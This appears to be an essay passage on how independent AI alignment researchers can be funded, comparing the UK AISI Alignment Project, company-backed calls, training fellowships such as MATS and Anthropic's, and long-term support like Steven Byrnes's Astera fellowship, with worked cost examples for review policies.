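Governments can pay for alignment research without expecting anyone to sell a product. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and new partners later brought the total to £27 million. Researchers who won a grant could stop raising money for up to two years, but had to follow an approved plan and report on it regularly.

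The project offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing credits and advice from AISI's alignment researchers. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists partners including the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and four companies with a commercial interest in AI: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### The first round

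The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About 7% of applicants succeeded, close to the 6% at grantmaking.ai, but the grants were far larger, averaging roughly £450,000, or about 16 times the Long-Term Future Fund's usual grant.

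UK AISI described three of the projects. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language people can follow. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how incentives affect AI systems and what they should remember or forget. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. These are established researchers at well-known institutions, but AISI chose the examples, so they may not be typical.

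AISI originally said a second round would open in summer 2026. By August it was telling applicants that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Anyone who had prepared a proposal in the spring had to find another funder.

### The research agenda

Projects had to address one of two questions from UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, or how to design systems that don't try to.

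The agenda breaks these down into problems for particular disciplines, including complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, and arranges them roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental. This lets a mathematician or economist find a question in familiar terms without first reading twenty years of writing about alignment. AISI explained in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it also deliberately chose areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated.

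The Alignment Project also welcomed proposals on problems it had not listed. But an applicant with an unusual theory still had to show that it was relevant to one of the two questions, and reviewers would accept that more readily for a listed problem.

### How AISI chose projects

Applicants first sent in an expression of interest. They had up to 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for what they would deliver and when, and 200 for the budget. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also asked for the team's five most relevant earlier outputs, such as papers, patents, preprints or products.

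Experts assigned by AISI, called "research sponsors", judged these forms on five criteria, all of which an application had to pass: relevance, feasibility, originality, usefulness in practice, and whether the team could deliver. AISI's timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the first decisions. If AISI kept to it, the sponsors had to judge most of the 800 applications quickly. This stage mattered most because it removed seven in eight applicants, while more than half of those shortlisted received money.

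Shortlisted applicants spent three or four weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor. Expert reviewers and a board then assessed the full applications. The sponsor took no part in the final decision, because someone who has helped write a proposal may become its advocate. At the Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, the manager who interviewed an applicant also scored the application.

Four of the five criteria concern the proposal rather than the people. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) stated no preference between theory and experiments, or between large teams and single researchers. But it told people changing careers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. Since applicants had to pass every criterion, an excellent idea couldn't make up for a record that reviewers found inadequate.

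AISI preferred links that reviewers could check, which is a problem for someone who has spent five years on private research. They may have learned a great deal but have few papers to list. One result published before the private work might be enough, but a newcomer wouldn't have one.

Under its criterion of practical use, AISI looks for "clear, tangible outputs", which is also an obstacle for some theoretical work. Soares, for example, could hardly have promised monthly deliverables from MIRI's work on "deconfusion". A theorist applying to AISI would do better to propose a narrower task, such as proving or refuting a particular conjecture.

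The lead applicant also had to have an employment contract with an eligible organisation for the full length of the grant, so most doctoral students could not lead a project. AISI said it would usually pair independent researchers with an organisation that could receive the money for them.

### Could private research qualify?

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's standard grant agreement covers only the projects it funds itself, and the other partners may set different terms. Companies, for example, could receive investment in exchange for shares, with separate rules on commercially sensitive results.

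The DSIT agreement lists publication as a cost that a research grant can cover, but does not appear to require grant holders to publish. AISI said it would decide any restrictions on publication case by case. Applicants could ask for dedicated computers if their work needed extra security. They had to explain how their findings would reach people who could use them, but that audience could be a few laboratories and officials rather than the public.

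Private research could therefore qualify, but the researcher would no longer control whether it stayed private. The recipient owns the results, but the government gets a permanent licence to reproduce, publish and sell them in support of other projects. The licence covers designs, reports and know-how as well as finished papers. The department can also use the application and progress reports in its publicity, and it alone decides whether freedom of information law allows it to withhold a document.

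The government might never use these powers on a dangerous result, which AISI has good reason to handle carefully. But a group like MIRI would no longer decide alone what to release. UK AISI's *How to apply* says the terms are not negotiable.

In return, a specialist would see the work while it was in progress. The department reviews each grant monthly, and the research sponsor usually holds a monthly call with the researcher. MIRI's donors had nothing like this when its largest private project was failing. Unlike Nvidia, which examined Safe Superintelligence's research, a government sponsor also has no commercial interest in selling chips.

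The agreement is less suited to research that changes direction. The recipient may not alter the funded work without the department's written consent, although the department may alter the work or the size of the grant after giving notice. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, and the department can demand repayment if it considers progress unsatisfactory. These rules protect taxpayers from paying for work that nobody does. But a mathematician who discovers in month three that an approach is hopeless has made progress of a kind, and would need consent to try another. The outcome would depend largely on whether the department could recognise that the failure was useful.

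### OpenAI's contribution

OpenAI gave the project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total. It argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. It also wanted to support work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped scaling as expected. Outside theorists are useful in that case because they haven't all committed to the same approach.

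This is a good argument for funding theory, and a surprisingly modest one for a company to make about its own methods. But researchers who take a company's money may hesitate to conclude that its products are unsafe, especially if they hope for another grant. The company can also influence the field without interfering in any project, by funding questions it finds comfortable.

OpenAI said its money would not influence selection and would only fund more of the already vetted projects. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helped administer the grant. AISI considered conflicts of interest from the first review and kept the final panel separate from the sponsors.

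These safeguards guard well against an assessor who favours a friend. They do less about a funder's own preferences, because UK AISI's guidance allowed each partner to review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI joined after the experts had done their reviews, so its assurance may well be accurate, but Anthropic and Amazon were partners from the launch. The guidance doesn't specify how much a partner's score counts, or whether an AI company can decline to pay for a project that criticises it. Publishing which partner paid for each project would help outsiders check.

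Letting partners read applications also creates the same infohazard problem as at Lightcone Commons, since AI companies are among the readers.

AISI's work depends on early access to the companies' models, so it has its own reason to stay on good terms with them. Still, a researcher is probably more independent with a grant from this pool than with one directly from OpenAI. If OpenAI withdrew, the pool would lose a fifth of its money, and a government body would still choose the projects.

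Private donors don't entirely avoid the problem either. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Public money is one of the few sources that wouldn't shrink automatically if AI shares crashed. But a government programme can stop for other reasons, as the missing second round shows.

### Three other calls

Other open calls ask for quite different things in return.

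| Call | What it offers | What the recipient takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1m, plus compute and advice | An approved plan, regular reports and a final report |
| Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind | Up to $2m to develop an idea, up to $20m to build an organisation | Founding and running an organisation |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in computing credits | Safety research on open-weight models |
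| Foresight Institute | Typically $30,000 to $100,000, plus office space and compute | Regular work at a hub in San Francisco or Berlin, and open-source results |

Project Tailwind is the most generous. Astral Codex Ten quoted its limits and added that teams with a strong record could receive more. But Coefficient wants founders, so a theorist who needs $80,000 a year to do research would have to hire people, manage them and eventually raise money for their salaries too.

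The theorist might be better off joining an organisation someone else has founded. Coefficient Giving reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it approved $10 million for an institute for mathematicians 12 days after first discussing it with the founder, Jacob Tsimerman. He hoped to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027, and people who join won't have to apply for grants. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, so a stranger shouldn't expect the same treatment from the funder.

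Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, announced its credits in August 2026, soon after releasing two models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. The credits pay for using Tinker, the company's service for training models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests, for example, studying how to build safeguards that survive later training, and says that proof of what such safeguards can't do would also be useful. Credits can save an experimenter a lot of money, but they don't replace a salary, and they are almost useless to someone who proves theorems.

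Foresight Institute's grants pay for people, but its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* strongly favours applicants who will work regularly at one of its hubs or visit for intensive periods. It considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. A lonely researcher already in Berlin may value the company as much as the money, but the condition may rule out the grant for someone with a family in another country.

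Foresight also wants projects that use AI as their main tool and can show concrete results within one to three years. These requirements and its open-source rule exclude most private theoretical work.

### How much fundraising a grant replaces

Suppose, for illustration, that an expression of interest takes two working days and a full application another 15. A winner of the Alignment Project's first round would have spent 17 days to obtain, on average, £450,000, which is far better than asking ten small donors every year. But all applicants together would have spent about 3,100 days, or 52 days per funded project, and most of that work would have produced nothing unless they could reuse it. Foresight reduces the waste by offering to share promising applications with Lightcone Commons.

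The length of a grant matters as much as its size. UK AISI recommended 6 to 24 months for projects in general, but only 4 to 6 months for those it funded directly. Final decisions were due 8 to 10 weeks after the application deadline. To avoid a gap in funding, someone on a six-month grant would have to apply for the next one by about month four, much like people who relied on the Long-Term Future Fund's short grants. The DSIT agreement at least lets recipients charge for time spent developing future research proposals.

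Small groups also need savings to accept the money, because the department normally pays monthly in arrears. If a group spends £20,000 a month from the start of March, it can claim for March in the first half of April and might not receive the money until the middle of May, when it would have spent about £50,000. A university can easily wait that long, but a new nonprofit might have to raise money from donors to start work on a grant it had already won, unless AISI agreed to make one payment in advance.

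A longer grant could still give a researcher with a clear question two years of fairly uninterrupted work. Someone still looking for the right question would have to invent a plan in order to apply, then follow it or ask permission to abandon it. Money tied to the person rather than the project would suit them better.

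## Fellowships and salaries that free researchers from fundraising

AI safety has two very different kinds of fellowship. Training fellowships give newcomers a mentor, a stipend and a first project for a few weeks or months. Others, offered by a few foundations, pay established researchers for years and let them choose their own work. Training fellowships reach far more people, but the fellows usually have to look for money again soon afterwards.

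### Training fellowships

MATS, whose mentors come from AI companies and nonprofits, says it had trained 446 fellows before its summer 2026 programme. Anthropic started its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) describes a small fellowship that MIRI's governance team planned for 2026. The table also draws on MATS's autumn announcement and Anthropic's job page.

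| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $8,000 a month |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | about $15,000 a month |
| MIRI governance fellowship | 8 weeks | $1,200 a week | not stated |

Anthropic's stipend would come to about $200,000 over a full year, and MATS's and MIRI's to roughly $60,000 each. MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS's *Autumn 2026* says that about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received one.

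Under MIRI's plan, fellows had one week to choose or design a project and seven weeks to carry it out. Suggested subjects included how to detect a hidden AI training run and what legal powers a US president has to halt AI development. These are governance questions, so the fellowship offered little to someone working on alignment theory.

### How the programmes choose people

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. According to MATS's analysis of its selection process, a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest, and the best 600 or so applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

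For experimental researchers, MATS based 50% of the score on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. It counted the research score in full only if the applicant's experience was directly relevant. It multiplied the score by 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring field and by 0.6 for experience in a distant one. A physicist with a research score of 90 out of 100 could lose 18 points from the total.

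MATS asked applicants to its autumn programme for two references and tested the experimental researchers among them on research judgement and coding (Opportunities for Youth, 2026). Such tests help people who have no work they can show, such as someone who has spent three years on secret research, because they can still solve a problem in front of an assessor.

Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. MIRI wanted people with some experience of research or policy who could work alone for long stretches. In the comments on MIRI's announcement, someone who reviews applications wrote that even a first screening would be considerably harder without written answers. A reader suggested asking a single question and telling applicants what a good answer looked like, so that insiders would have less of an advantage. This would also make it easier for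 all applicants to write what the reviewer hoped to read.

### What happens to the fellows

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and that the programme has produced over 215 publications in four years. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship.

Neither figure shows how much difference the programme made. MATS picks about one applicant in eighteen from a group who already want to work on AI safety, and many of them would probably have entered the field without it. A better test, which MATS could try because it has ranked lists of applicants, would compare people who received offers with those who narrowly missed.

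In 2025 MATS also asked alumni what the programme had done for them, and 123 replied. They most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Still, the replies suggest that a training fellowship makes it easier for donors to judge researchers they don't know, because fellows leave with a referee and often a paper. The Long-Term Future Fund relied on mentors' references when it funded four MATS alumni in 2023.

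### Short terms, hosts and jobs at AI companies

A few months can be enough for an experiment. One group of Anthropic fellows found that a model trained on number sequences generated by another model could acquire that model's preference for owls, even though the sequences had nothing to do with owls. This happened only when both models had started from the same base model.

Theory takes longer to learn. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, offered a ten-week fellowship in 2026. It estimated that people need about six weeks to understand enough of the subject to see how it bears on the research problems, which leaves about four weeks for research.

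Short fellowships also only postpone fundraising. If a grant decision takes two months, a fellow in a ten-week programme has to apply in the second week to get an answer before the money ends, and by then they have no results to show. An extension can delay that application by up to a year, which is much more useful to a theorist than the original ten weeks.

Fellows depend on their hosts for research topics as well as money. Anthropic's mentors propose projects that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose from these and help shape them. This is a sensible way to teach beginners, but a newcomer who thinks Anthropic's whole approach to alignment is mistaken would probably struggle to find a suitable project there. MATS has a wider range of mentors, though applicants still need to interest one of them.

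Many fellows then go to work for the host. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company full-time to work on safety. They may do excellent alignment research there, but they are no longer independent, and a donor who wanted outside scrutiny of AI companies has lost a potential researcher. Pay adds to the attraction, since a fellow who has been earning at a rate of $200,000 a year might earn far less on grants.

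It is harder to tell how many MATS alumni join AI companies. In the alumni survey, at least half of each cohort's respondents fall under "AI safety org" and at least half under "frontier lab", but the two groups overlap too much to show where people currently work.

### Steven Byrnes and the Astera Institute

Since August 2022 the Astera Institute, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has paid Steven Byrnes to work on AI alignment. A theorist might hope for this kind of support after a training fellowship. Byrnes is a physicist who worked until 2021 at Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory.

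Byrnes thinks that human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm in the cortex, and that somebody will eventually copy or reinvent it. The resulting AI would need a reward function, the part of the program that defines which outcomes are good. Byrnes expects that its developers won't know what to put in that function, so he is trying to work this out in advance. One of his approaches is to study how the brain produces compassion and other social instincts, in case something similar would work in a machine.

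Byrnes took up AI alignment as a hobby in 2019 and wrote about it when his job and children left him time. Then a grant for a year of full-time work arrived "out of the blue", he wrote on the forum LessWrong. It came from Beth Barnes through a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a randomly drawn winner decides where the money goes. Another researcher whom Barnes funded was pleased to see how different Byrnes's work was from their own.

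The grant lasted from March 2021 to August 2022, according to Byrnes's *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*. Between January and May 2022 he published his main work, a series of 15 posts introducing the safety of brain-like AI, so Astera could read it before deciding to support him. The earlier donor took a larger risk by backing him when he had only written in his spare time.

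Astera says it occasionally identifies exceptional people who need time and flexibility, and typically supports them for several years with "maximum autonomy". It lists only three such fellows, including Byrnes. One of the others is a professor of psychology and computer science, and the other is a pioneer of quantum computing, so this route isn't open to many newcomers.

Byrnes has used the freedom to follow his curiosity into subjects far from AI. His selected publications include nearly 60 posts from September 2022 to January 2025, about half of them on neuroscience and psychology with no obvious connection to AI safety. One proposes a theory of laughter, which is a reasonable subject for someone trying to understand social instincts but would have been hard to promise to a funder who wanted deliverables on alignment.

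Byrnes can also change direction without asking permission. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) explains that he turned from neuroscience to alignment at the start of 2025 because he expected diminishing returns from more neuroscience. He planned a piece about a world with many competing AI systems, but gave up after making a lot of notes and remaining confused. He also spent a week on the heritability of human traits after reading a book about it over the winter break, and later found the detour surprisingly useful. Some of these changes might have needed written consent under the British government's standard grant agreement.

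Byrnes's main work that year went slowly, and he compared it to wading through waist-deep mud. To keep his spirits up, he kept a list of things he had learned. He had two general plans for aligning brain-like AI and concluded that both had severe problems, which might have no solution. For 2026, he intended to keep trying, or to make progress towards proving that no solution exists.

The arrangement seems to suit him unusually well. He told Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, that he hates management, mentorship and hands-on work, and doesn't have to do any of them. He likes arguing patiently about technical points online, and said he finds it easy to do parts of the job that other independent researchers struggle with. Someone who needs a supervisor or a laboratory might do much worse with the same money.

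Byrnes still depends on one funder. If Astera lost interest, he would have to ask readers for monthly payments on the website Patreon, as a researcher did in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. One reader recommended adding a $10,000-a-month option, reasoning that nobody can choose an option that isn't offered.

Astera openly releases everything it funds, so its fellowships can't support private research. A researcher who feared that an idea might speed up AI capabilities would need a different funder. Astera also refuses to pay for publication in journals. This doesn't hurt Byrnes, who wrote in a comment on Manifund that he sometimes considers peer-reviewed journals but always decides against them.

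### Evidence from biology

The best-known attempt to compare funding people with funding projects comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists on R01 grants, the standard project grants of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), as MIT News explains. HHMI, a large American nonprofit, gives scientists long-term, flexible funding and tolerates early failure. The HHMI investigators in the study were appointed between 1993 and 1995, according to Slate.

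Azoulay and his colleagues adjusted for differences in the scientists' earlier records and looked at how their output changed after the HHMI appointments. They found that HHMI investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than NIH-funded scientists with similar records, and were more likely to explore new subjects.

But HHMI chose people it expected to do well. Researchers can adjust for published papers, but not for promise that only the selectors saw. Suppose 100 scientists have identical records, and 50 of them also have an excellent unpublished idea. Whoever funds them, those 50 will each write four important papers in the next five years, and the others will each write two. The selectors recognise many of the good ideas in interviews and appoint 20 people, 16 of whom have one.

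The appointed scientists will average 3.6 important papers and the rest 2.85, so the programme appears to raise output by 26%, even though the money had no effect.

HHMI's support also combined several advantages, including time, freedom and prestige, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. Its investigators were already accomplished scientists, so the study gives a donor some reason to offer a proven theorist five years instead of one, but hardly any reason to do the same for a beginner.

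### What scientists say they would do

Fast Grants, a programme that made quick funding decisions for COVID-19 research, later surveyed its recipients and got 81 responses. More than 55% of respondents said they spent over a quarter of their working hours on grant applications, according to a report in Nature reposted by plawiuk (2021). 78%, or about 63 people, said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints.

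Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 64% of surveyed grant recipients said their work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped up their work by a few months.

These answers deserve some weight because scientists know how they spend their days. But few people record their hours, and someone who resents writing applications may overestimate the time it takes. Recipients also have reason to praise a programme that has just paid them, and "a lot" could mean anything from a new experiment to a new field.

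Time spent on applications isn't all wasted. In *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, Myers (2022) found in a survey of scientists' time that those who spent more time raising money did not spend significantly less on research. He interprets this as a sign that writing a proposal has some scientific value. That is plausible, since a proposal forces a researcher to explain why an idea might work, but the finding may also reflect that the most energetic scientists do more of both.

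There is also reason to doubt that so many scientists would change course. Using NIH data, Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that funders had to offer substantial money for a particular topic to get scientists to change direction even slightly. Scientists may be more willing to move to a subject they chose themselves, but they would still have to learn new methods and give up some of their existing expertise.

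In another survey, American professors described how they would use grants of different sizes and lengths. Longer grants made only those with tenure more willing to take risks. Independent researchers are in a similar position to the professors without tenure. A three-year grant still ends, and a researcher with no job to return to may spend the third year on safe work that will impress the next funder.

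### Judging the person once

A donor who funds a person instead of a project has to judge at the start whether the researcher is likely to choose good problems for years, rather than decide every six months whether a theory is promising. Most of the evidence for that judgement comes from work the researcher has already done.

Byrnes had an unusual amount of public evidence that a funder could use to judge him. Before he took up AI, he spent four years checking the claims for cold fusion, a supposed way to produce nuclear energy at low temperatures. He wrote 29 blog posts and concluded that the sceptics were right. A funder who read them would learn that he could work for years without pay or supervision and then admit that the effect wasn't real. The same funder could judge from his AI posts whether he understood the alignment problem. It isn't clear how much weight Astera gave to any of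 this.

Most newcomers have no comparable record, and few can build one in their evenings. A training fellowship helps them build one faster, through a first paper and a mentor's reference. This moves the most important judgement to the people who choose the fellows. When MATS's scoring system marks down an applicant for experience in a distant field, it may also affect which long-term funders hear of that person.

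Someone whose best work is private is harder to judge. A mathematician might have published two good papers by 2018 and then spent five years on secret research. A funder can read the papers but can't learn much from them about whether the mathematician's judgement has improved since. Former colleagues know more, but they may have believed in the same failed approach.

A funder in this position could give the mathematician an unfamiliar problem and spend a day discussing it with them. This would test the skills that five years of private work should have developed, and the mathematician would not have to reveal the work. It would take perhaps two days of an expert's time, which is little compared with several years' salary. It would be less useful for judging whether the secret project was any good, but a funder who wants to support the person doesn't need to know that.

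### Unproductive years

Researchers with long-term support may achieve nothing for years and still be paid. Laziness is probably the smaller part of the problem. A hard-working theorist can pursue a bad idea for a long time, and nobody is obliged to tell them it is bad.

Public work reduces this danger. In 2025, a coworker of Byrnes found a critical mistake in a draft of two posts, and Byrnes rethought and completely rewrote them. A sceptical reader's questions led to two other posts. Byrnes ended his annual review by inviting anyone who thought he should spend his time differently to make their case. Still, he joked to Shapira that we will find out whether his work was productive in the afterlife, once we know whether AI has killed everybody.

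Funders could add a review after two years, but its value depends on how well the reviewer can judge the work. Suppose a donor supports ten researchers at $100,000 a year each, four of them would produce something valuable by the end of year five, and anyone who loses funding produces nothing. A good reviewer ends funding for five of the six unproductive researchers and, by mistake, for one productive one. A reviewer who can't understand the research does no better than chance and ends funding for half of each group.

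| Policy | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years for everyone | $5.0m | 4 | $1.25m |
| Good review after two years | $3.2m | 3 | $1.07m |
| Coin-toss review after two years | $3.5m | 2 | $1.75m |

The good review makes each success somewhat cheaper but loses one of the four successes. The review that is no better than a coin toss is worse than no review. A donor who can't find a competent reader for private work should therefore hesitate before demanding regular proof of progress, even though doing so feels responsible.

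A review can also tempt researchers to hide bad news, since they may lose their salary if they admit that an approach has failed. A funder could reduce this temptation by promising a further year's pay to anyone whose support ends. In the example, this would add $600,000 to the cost of the good review and raise the cost per success to about $1.27 million, slightly more than with no review. That is a lot to pay if researchers would have been honest anyway, but it would give someone who had just abandoned five years of work time to write down what went wrong and look for a job or another grant.
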